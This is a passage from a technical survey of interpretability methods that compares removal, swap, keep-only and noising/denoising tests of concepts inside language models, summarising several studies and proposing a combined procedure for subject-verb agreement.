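The reverse disagreement is easier to produce in theory than to find in published measurements. It can arise from collateral damage, which Jiang's random controls measure directly. In the small models on Dyck, INLP deleted 100 of 128 dimensions, and deleting 100 random ones lowered the models' accuracy by 0.31 to 0.64. If INLP had deleted that many dimensions to erase a concept the models ignored, the drop would have looked like strong evidence that the concept mattered.

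This damage depends on more than the size of the edit. In the fine-tuned Mamba, deleting about 255 random directions reduced performance by 0.013 on Parity and 0.103 on Dyck. Parity has two answers and Dyck has eleven, so the Dyck model probably has less room for error. A random control from one task therefore can't replace a control on another. The value substituted during removal can also do harm, as in the theory section's model that uses only the size of a number. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* checked for this by rerunning its main deletion experiments with an average in place of zero.

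Patching can also miss a concept the model relies on when the source and base prompts have the same value for it. For example, patching the occupation from "Joe Biden worked as a" into "Angela Merkel worked as a" leaves the answer at "politician", while erasing occupation could make the answer wrong. Patching in a tennis player's occupation would show whether the answer depends on occupation.

In real experiments, the overlap can be harder to see, particularly if the concept has several values and the edited direction separates only some of them.

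Measured cases of this disagreement appear to be rare. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports one, in a study of how a language model makes decisions involving pain and pleasure. The researchers edited the residual stream at the last word after layer 15 and measured the margin between the scores of two possible answers. The margin was 1.25 without an edit and stayed there when they replaced the activation with the average for pleasure or for pain. Ablating the activation lowered it to 1.125. The researchers conclude that this site contributes to the decision, although their particular swap didn't change it.

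The case is weak. The effect is a tenth of the margin, at one site, and the swap used averages over many texts instead of the activation from a single run. Both margins are also exact multiples of 0.125. Models often run in a 16-bit format that can store values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125, so if the answer scores were in that range, the whole effect could be a single rounding step. A convincing demonstration would need a larger effect, random controls for the ablation, and a swap elsewhere in the model that changes the answer, to show that the method works.

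### Four pairs of results

For each combination of results, the table lists possible explanations and a check that would help tell them apart. "Works" means the swap produces the answer the hypothesis predicts.

| Swap | Removal | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Hurts | The model relies on the edited part | Delete and swap random directions of the same number and size, which should do much less |
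| Works | Hurts | Both edits act through a dormant pathway | Copy the whole component, then only the part of the direction that can affect the output |
| Works | Harmless | The removal left the concept readable | Train a new probe on the edited activations |
| Works | Harmless | A backup or a second copy does the work | Remove the suspected backup together with the original |
| Works | Harmless | The rest of the activation favours the right answer, but only weakly | Record how strongly the model prefers the answer, as well as which answer it gives |
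| Works | Harmless | The swap uses a dormant pathway, and the removal edited a larger unit | Repeat the swap in the residual stream |
| Fails | Hurts | The removal damaged something else | Match random deletions in number and size, and test a task that doesn't need the concept |
| Fails | Hurts | Both inputs have the same value for the concept | Choose a source with a different value |
| Fails | Hurts | The model never produces the value that the removal put in | Repeat the removal with a different neutral value |
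| Fails | Harmless | The model doesn't use the concept at that place | Run both edits at other layers and word positions |
| Fails | Harmless | The edits missed the concept | Train a new probe, and copy the whole activation at the same place |
| Fails | Harmless | Many units share the concept, and the edits changed only one | Edit the shared direction in the layer's whole output |

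## Designs that combine the two tests

Many of the disagreements in the previous section came from comparing different kinds of edits. Jiang, for example, deleted one direction in the erasure test but copied 768 numbers in the patching test. Running both tests on the same directions, with the same sentences and the same measure of success, avoids this problem. Several studies do this at least in part.

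### Keeping only the concept

Removal deletes the concept's directions and keeps the rest of the activation. Keep-only probing does the reverse. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, introduced it under the name mnestic probing, as a counterpart to amnesic probing. Both methods start from the directions that INLP finds. If $R$ is the projection onto all of those directions, the two edits are

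$$h_{\text{removal}} = h - Rh \qquad h_{\text{keep-only}} = Rh$$

Keep-only probing can detect redundant copies that removal misses. The two-copy model from the theory section, $y = 2h_1 + h_2$, still produces the right verb when either copy is removed. For a plural subject, keeping only $h_1$ gives $y = 2$ and keeping only $h_2$ gives $y = 1$, so each copy is enough on its own to produce the right verb.

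Rozanova and colleagues tested the method on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differ in one noun phrase. The answer depends on how the two nouns are related (a dog is a kind of animal, for example) and on monotonicity, which is whether the rest of the sentence allows replacing a noun with a more general one or with a more specific one. "A dog is barking" entails "An animal is barking", but "No animal is barking" entails "No dog is barking". A model that solves the task properly has to use both features, so the experimenters knew what result to expect from a removal test.

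They edited the final activation of several fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT), just before the classifier that gives the answer. In one RoBERTa model, amnesic probing gave these accuracies:

| What INLP removed | New probe, before and after | Inference task, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the nouns | 80.6%, 40.2% | 79.8%, 79.9% |
| Monotonicity | 87.7%, 41.4% | 79.8%, 79.7% |
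| Both features, as one combined label | 64.5%, 20.5% | 79.8%, 80.1% |
| The answer itself | 78.1%, 40.6% | 79.8%, 78.2% |

The usual logic of amnesic probing implies that this model uses neither the two features nor its own answer. In a second RoBERTa model, removing the answer lowered performance by 16.5 points, but removing the two features again had almost no effect. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP deletes too little when a concept has only two or three values, because the activation has many dimensions and probably holds the information redundantly. The matched random control doesn't help detect this, because deleting a few random directions has no effect either.

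The last row of the table has a second possible explanation. Rozanova and colleagues treat the classifier on top of the activation as linear, but it may not be. A frozen linear classifier is a linear probe, so if it still gets 78% right, a new linear probe should be able to do about as well. The new probe got 41%. Either INLP's probes were far from the best available, or the classifier isn't linear. RoBERTa's usual classifier has a hidden layer with a nonlinear step, so it may have used a trace of the answer that linear probes could not detect.

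In the keep-only test, the classifier received the probe directions a few at a time. Its accuracy rose sharply at once with the directions for the answer and for the combined label, and almost as sharply with those for the relation between the nouns. With the directions for monotonicity, it rose barely faster than with random directions. The keep-only test therefore distinguished between features that the removal test had not.

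Sets of three random directions sometimes matched the accuracy of the full activation and sometimes fell far below it, so a single random set can mislead either way. Accuracy also has to rise eventually as the experimenter restores more of the activation, so only a comparison with many random sets is informative.

A good keep-only result is evidence that the classifier can do the task from these directions alone, which is sufficiency in Schiffman's sense. It doesn't establish that the classifier relies on them when the rest of the activation is present.

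### Scoring both parts of an activation

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, split each activation into the part inside a concept subspace and the part outside it. Without using a probe, they then measure how much information each part gives the language model about the grammatical number of the next verb.

Their reason for avoiding probes also applies to the refit check. If a language used "walk" only with plural subjects and "go" only with singular ones, an edit that deleted exactly the number direction would still leave information about which verb was used in the activation. A new probe could then infer number from the verb, so the refit check would indicate that the removal had failed even though the edit deleted the right direction. To pass the check, the researcher would have to delete the verb's identity as well.

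Guerner and colleagues break this link by recombining activations. They take the outside part from one text, pair it with concept parts from many other texts, and average the model's predictions. If the average still favours plural verbs for some texts and singular verbs for others, the outside part must hold number. They then do the same with the roles reversed. This gives two scores:

$$\text{erasure} = 1 - \frac{I_q(C; H_\perp)}{I(C; H)} \qquad \text{encapsulation} = \frac{I_q(C; H_\parallel)}{I(C; H)}$$

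Here $I(C;H)$ is the mutual information between the concept $C$ and the activation $H$, or how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the concept. $H_\parallel$ is the concept part, $H_\perp$ is the rest, and the subscript $q$ marks quantities computed on the recombined activations. Erasure is the share of the information that is lost when the concept part is removed. Encapsulation is the share that the concept part contains by itself.

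Two more scores check for side effects. Containment is high if the concept part tells the model little about the next word beyond its number, and stability is high if the outside part keeps everything else. A perfect concept subspace would score 1 on all four. Using a one-dimensional subspace from LEACE, they found:

| Score | GPT-2 large, verb number | Llama 2, verb number | French GPT-2, adjective gender |
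|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Removing the subspace deletes about three quarters of the information about number in the two English models, but the subspace alone retains only about half. In GPT-2 large, the part outside the subspace keeps 0.22 of this information and the subspace keeps 0.52, so neither carries the remaining quarter alone. The model probably needs both parts together to express that quarter, or predicts less confidently from combinations it never produces. The result was more extreme in one model for ambience, a concept from restaurant reviews, with erasure at 0.84 and encapsulation at 0.09. A researcher who ran only the removal would have thought that the subspace held nearly all the information about ambience. Guerner and colleagues could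 not tell whether the imperfect scores came from correlated features that caused errors in LEACE or from nonlinear encoding.

They then used the same subspace to set the concept's value. The edit replaces the concept part of the activation with the concept part from other texts that have the wanted number, and averages the predictions over those texts, so it is a swap with many sources. It made both English models prefer the requested verb form almost as often as the unedited models prefer the correct one. For French gender, it did worse than plain erasure. The English subspace held only half the information about number, so an edit can control the output well without capturing all of the concept. They made the edit at the end of the network, where the activation feeds almost directly into the verb scores, so its success is weak evidence of how the model tracks the subject's number in earlier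 layers.

In another test with one fixed subspace, Guerner and colleagues compared erasing a concept with setting its value. They used CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the food. The reference effect is the change in a sentiment classifier's prediction after the rewrite. On five-star ratings, setting the value instead of erasing the concept reduced the error in the direction of the estimated effect (0 is perfect) from 0.77 to 0.58 in BERT and from 0.83 to 0.59 in RoBERTa. In GPT-2, this error stayed near 1 with either edit. The error in the size of the effect fell from 0.71 to 0.61 in BERT and from 0.80 to 0.76 in RoBERTa, and barely changed in GPT-2.

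### Sorting connections by noising and denoising

In Chen and colleagues' corollary, noising misses part of every OR gate and denoising misses part of every AND gate. Chen and colleagues turn these blind spots into a method for classifying the connections between components:

1. Find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, on the same prompts and with the same number of connections.
2. Label connections that only noising finds as AND.
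3. Label connections that only denoising finds as OR.
4. Label connections that both find as ADDER.

The two circuits need to be the same size. If the noising circuit were much larger, the denoising circuit would be too small to include some of its additive connections, and step 2 would wrongly label them AND.

Running both kinds of patching also makes the circuits more repeatable. A typical search corrupts one connection at a time and drops it if the output doesn't change, so the result can depend on the order of the search. In an OR gate with inputs A and B, a search that corrupts A first drops A, then keeps B because corrupting B now breaks the gate. A search in the other order keeps A. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds for each of three search methods and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed. On the Mary and John task, with circuits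 of 1,000 connections, running both kinds of patching lowered this count by 22 for a greedy search, by 90 for a method that learns which connections to keep, and by 5 for a gradient method.

They then deleted the circuits from GPT-2 small. Deleting a combined circuit hurt the model more than deleting a noising-only circuit of the same size on the Mary and John task, a task about comparing years, and a grammatical agreement task. When they kept only the circuit, the combined and noising-only versions reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, and denoising-only circuits did worse. The combined method's advantage is therefore in finding everything that contributes, which the usual test of running a circuit alone doesn't measure.

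The labels support the claim that two connections can replace each other, or that each needs the other, which neither patching direction supports alone. But the labels depend partly on the search method. The greedy search found almost equal numbers of the three types, while the method that learns which connections to keep found far more ADDER connections. The procedure also classifies connections, not concepts, and both of its tests copy activations between runs, so neither removes a concept.

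### Removal and swap on one scale

The closest model for a full test of a concept is *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, which traces subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Its measure is the agreement gap $G$, the average difference in log probability between the right verb and the wrong one. The researchers define

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{removed}}}{G_{\text{base}}} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{source}}}$$

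The removal replaces the activations with their averages over many sentences, and the swap replaces them with activations copied from a sentence that differs only in the subject's number. $G_{\text{source}}$ is the model's score on that sentence with the base sentence's verb still counted as correct, so it is negative.

Suppose the components' contributions to the gap add up, and one component contributes a share $s$. Removing it lowers the gap from $G$ to $(1-s)G$, and swapping it lowers the gap to $(1-2s)G$ when $G_{\text{source}} = -G$. The removal score divides the drop by $G$ and the swap score divides it by $2G$, so both scores equal $s$. In the two-copy model, both scores for $h_1$ are 67%, although only the swap changes the verb. A difference between the scores is therefore a sign that components interact. For example, if a backup replaced $h_1$ completely whenever $h_1$ was zero,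 the swap would score 100% and removal 0%.

The researchers chose the circuit using one set of sentences and scored it on 192 other pairs. The gap on those pairs is 3.48 before any edit.

| What they edited | Necessity (removal) | Sufficiency (swap) |
|---|---|---|
| All components on the route they studied | 83% | 88% |
| 18 neurons and one attention head | 78% | 83% |
| The head alone | 67% | 68% |
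| One direction in the head's output | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| The other 255 directions in the head's output | −4.5% | −3.3% |

The route has about 6,000 times as many neurons as the small circuit, yet adds only 5 points to each score. For the single direction, the two scores agree almost exactly, as they should if the head's contribution simply adds to the others. The researchers found this direction with DAS, which trains only on swaps, so the removal score is a test the direction was not trained to pass. Copying the direction had about the same effect as copying the whole head, and copying the other 255 directions did nothing. A random direction would lie almost entirely among those 255, so copying it would probably do nothing either.

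The circuit also worked on sentences the researchers had not used to find it. Necessity and sufficiency were 86% and 89% with a relative clause about the subject, 76% and 80% with the other main type of relative clause, and 73% and 82% on 80 Wikipedia sentences. In simple sentences with nothing between subject and verb, they were 67% and 78%. The gap may mean that something compensates for the removal in these sentences, though the test had only 32 pairs. The circuit failed when the researchers added an adverb to the templates.

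These results justify the claim that, on the route through this head, the subject's number travels to the verb position along one direction. They don't cover everything the model does with number. A second head carries a weaker version of the signal. The researchers also left out the first layer's MLP at the subject, because averaging its output badly disrupted the model's behaviour in general, and they suspect that this MLP builds the number feature.

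### Studies whose second test is not a swap

Three other studies from 2026 combine removal or replacement with a sufficiency test of a different kind.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied how Llama 3.3 70B responds to requests that mildly conflict with its training, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model answered 58 of 100 such requests and replied to the other 42 with clarifying questions. Jalal-Kamali took the average activation before a clarifying reply, subtracted the average before an answer, and treated the result as the direction for this behaviour. He fitted it on half of the requests at layer 40, removed it from all 80 layers on the other half, then exchanged the halves. The number of clarifying replies was:

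| Test half | No edit | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The directions from the two halves were similar (a cosine of 0.82, where 1 means identical). The control, removing a random direction, changed the wording of at least 42 of the 50 replies but not the behaviour. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the original direction, though some clarifying replies remained, and a random direction of the same length may account for much less of the activation's variation.

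To test sufficiency, Jalal-Kamali steered the model by adding the direction at strengths from −12 to 12. The share of clarifying replies rose steadily from 0% to 86%, compared with 40% without steering. The strongest push was about as long as a typical activation at that layer, which has a length of 12.1. The result supports the claim that a push along the direction can produce the behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the values the model normally computes are enough to do so. Swapping those values between two requests would test that. The direction may also partly represent how ambiguous a request is. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter model, which had not written any of the replies, predicted them with 72% accuracy, against 87% for the probe on Llama 3.3 itself. Studies of refusal directions often pair removal with steering in the same way.

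Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, ran both tests on the same components of models that take images as well as text. They selected questions that a model answers correctly with the original image and wrongly with a plain grey one. To test necessity, they replaced the concept's part of the activations with its value from the grey-image run and checked whether the answer became wrong. To test sufficiency, they restored the original value and checked whether the right answer returned. These tests are noising and denoising within a subspace. The grey image supplies a neutral value that the model actually computes, unlike an average. But restoring a concept that the grey image lacks doesn't test whether the model would follow a different concept.

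Running both tests on the same questions gives a joint rate, the share of questions on which a component passes both. The separate rates don't determine it, since a component that passes each test on 80% of questions may pass both on as few as 60%. The joint rate is similar to the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) from the theory section, which also requires one case to pass in both directions.

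Huang and Wang also ran swaps in a separate experiment with flags. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a picture of the Canadian flag, asked for the country's capital, and replaced the part of the activations that represents Canada with the part that represents Australia. With five directions per country, nearly every answer changed to the new country's capital. A larger set of directions, based on different forms of the country's name, changed fewer than half. The answer "Canberra" may not mean that the model worked out the capital from the new country. The source run had the Australian flag and the same question, so its answer was also "Canberra", and the edit covered every layer of the language part. The swap may therefore have carried part of the finished answer, even though Huang and Wang excluded the names of capitals when they chose the directions.

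Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a model relies on the same internal features when it writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) as when it answers directly. They tested five models on four question sets, using a sparse autoencoder to split the activation at the answer position into features. Between 33% and 75% of the features were active in both the chain-of-thought run and the direct run. They deleted these shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

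The drop was much larger than the drop from deleting the same number of other active features, including a set matched for the size of the edit. Deleting further features from the direct run barely increased the drop. On one set of logic questions, deleting the shared features had 96% of the effect of deleting every active feature in Qwen3-8B, and 90% in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Overlap alone predicted the drop poorly, since above-average similarity between the two runs raised the chance of an above-average drop by only 8%. The drop also varied between layers, by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B, so a test at a single layer could support almost any conclusion about that model.

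To test sufficiency, Wang and colleagues kept only the shared features and found that they largely recovered the answer, unlike a random baseline. They could not have used a swap, which needs a defined alternative value, such as singular for plural, because a set of shared features has none. The results support the claim that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after written reasoning. It is less clear whether these features matter because they are shared, since deleting the same number of the most strongly active features had a slightly larger effect. The study also used only questions on which both runs gave the same answer, and its experiments don't show that the written reasoning causes the answer.

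### A combined procedure for subject-verb agreement

None of these studies includes every test suggested in the others, so the following procedure combines their methods and applies them to the choice between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet".

1. **Split the data.** Make sentence pairs that differ only in the subject's number, and balance the number of the other noun, so that "cabinet" and "cabinets" follow singular and plural subjects equally often. Use one set to fit the subspace, a second to choose the layer and word position, and a third, with different nouns, for the final results.

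2. **Fit one subspace.** Work in the residual stream, where a dormant pathway is less likely to mislead a swap. For a concept with two values, LEACE's formula corresponds to the projection

$$P = \frac{\sigma\sigma^\top\Sigma^{-1}}{\sigma^\top\Sigma^{-1}\sigma}$$

with $\sigma$ and $\Sigma$ as in the section on removal. Use this $P$ in the removal and swap formulas from the first section, and in the keep-only edit $\mu + P(h - \mu)$. A difference between the results can't then come from editing different directions. Fitting $P$ again on a separate half of the data, as Jalal-Kamali did with his direction, shows whether it is stable.

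3. **Swap both ways.** Copy singular values into plural sentences and plural values into singular ones, and report the two rates separately, along with the change in the agreement gap. Include sources with the same number as the base, which should change nothing. Also include pairs that call for different tenses. If the base is "Yesterday, the keys to the cabinet" and the source is "The key to the cabinet", a swap of number should change "were" to "was". A change to "is" would mean that the swap had copied the finished verb.

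4. **Remove the subspace.** Measure the gap for singular and plural sentences separately, because a model that falls back on one verb can look unharmed on half of them. Compute necessity and sufficiency on the same scale, as the agreement study does, and treat a clear difference between them as a sign of interaction or damage.

5. **Refit the probe.** Train new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited activations, using the balanced sentences, since a probe could otherwise read number from a correlated word. Repeat at the next few layers to find out whether the model rebuilds the concept.

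6. **Compare with random subspaces.** Use many of them, with the same number of dimensions and edits of the same average size, for the swap as well as for the removal. Report where the concept's effect falls among theirs. Check a task that doesn't depend on number, to detect other damage.

7. **Remove likely copies together.** Find other places where probes can read the subject's number, such as the subject itself, the words in between and the outputs of other attention heads. Fit a subspace for each, remove each one alone and then all of them at once, with a random control for the combined edit. If the joint damage is about the sum of the separate effects, the copies add up. If each removal is harmless alone and the joint one is not, they can replace each other.

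8. **Test other sentences.** Repeat the final measurements on relative clauses and natural text without refitting anything.

Steps 3 to 6 take little work once the subspace exists. Step 7 takes the most work and is the least complete, because it can only rule out copies that someone thought to look for.

### Wording the conclusion

Each claim should name the layer, the word position and the kind of sentence tested, because the results can change with any of them. The table gives wording that the combined results justify, provided that wherever an edit had an effect, matched random edits had a much smaller one.

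| Pattern of results | Justified wording |
|---|---|
| Swaps work both ways, removal brings the choice to chance, and new probes fail | "At this place, the model's choice of verb depends on the subject's number, and this subspace carries it." |
| Swaps work, removal is harmless, and new probes still succeed | "This subspace can control the verb. The removal was incomplete, so necessity is untested." |
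| Swaps work, removal is harmless, new probes fail, and joint removal hurts | "The model uses this subspace or another copy of number, and either can support the choice." |
| Swaps work, but removal is harmless even with every suspected copy gone | "Changing this subspace changes the verb. Whether the model normally uses it is open." |
| Swaps fail, but removal hurts | "The model needs something in these directions, which may not be the subject's number." |
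| Neither edit has an effect, and new probes fail | "On these sentences, the model doesn't need linearly readable number at this place." |
| Keep-only works, with no other test | "These directions are enough for the task when the rest of the activation is absent." |
| Steering works, with no swap | "A strong enough push along this direction changes the verb." |
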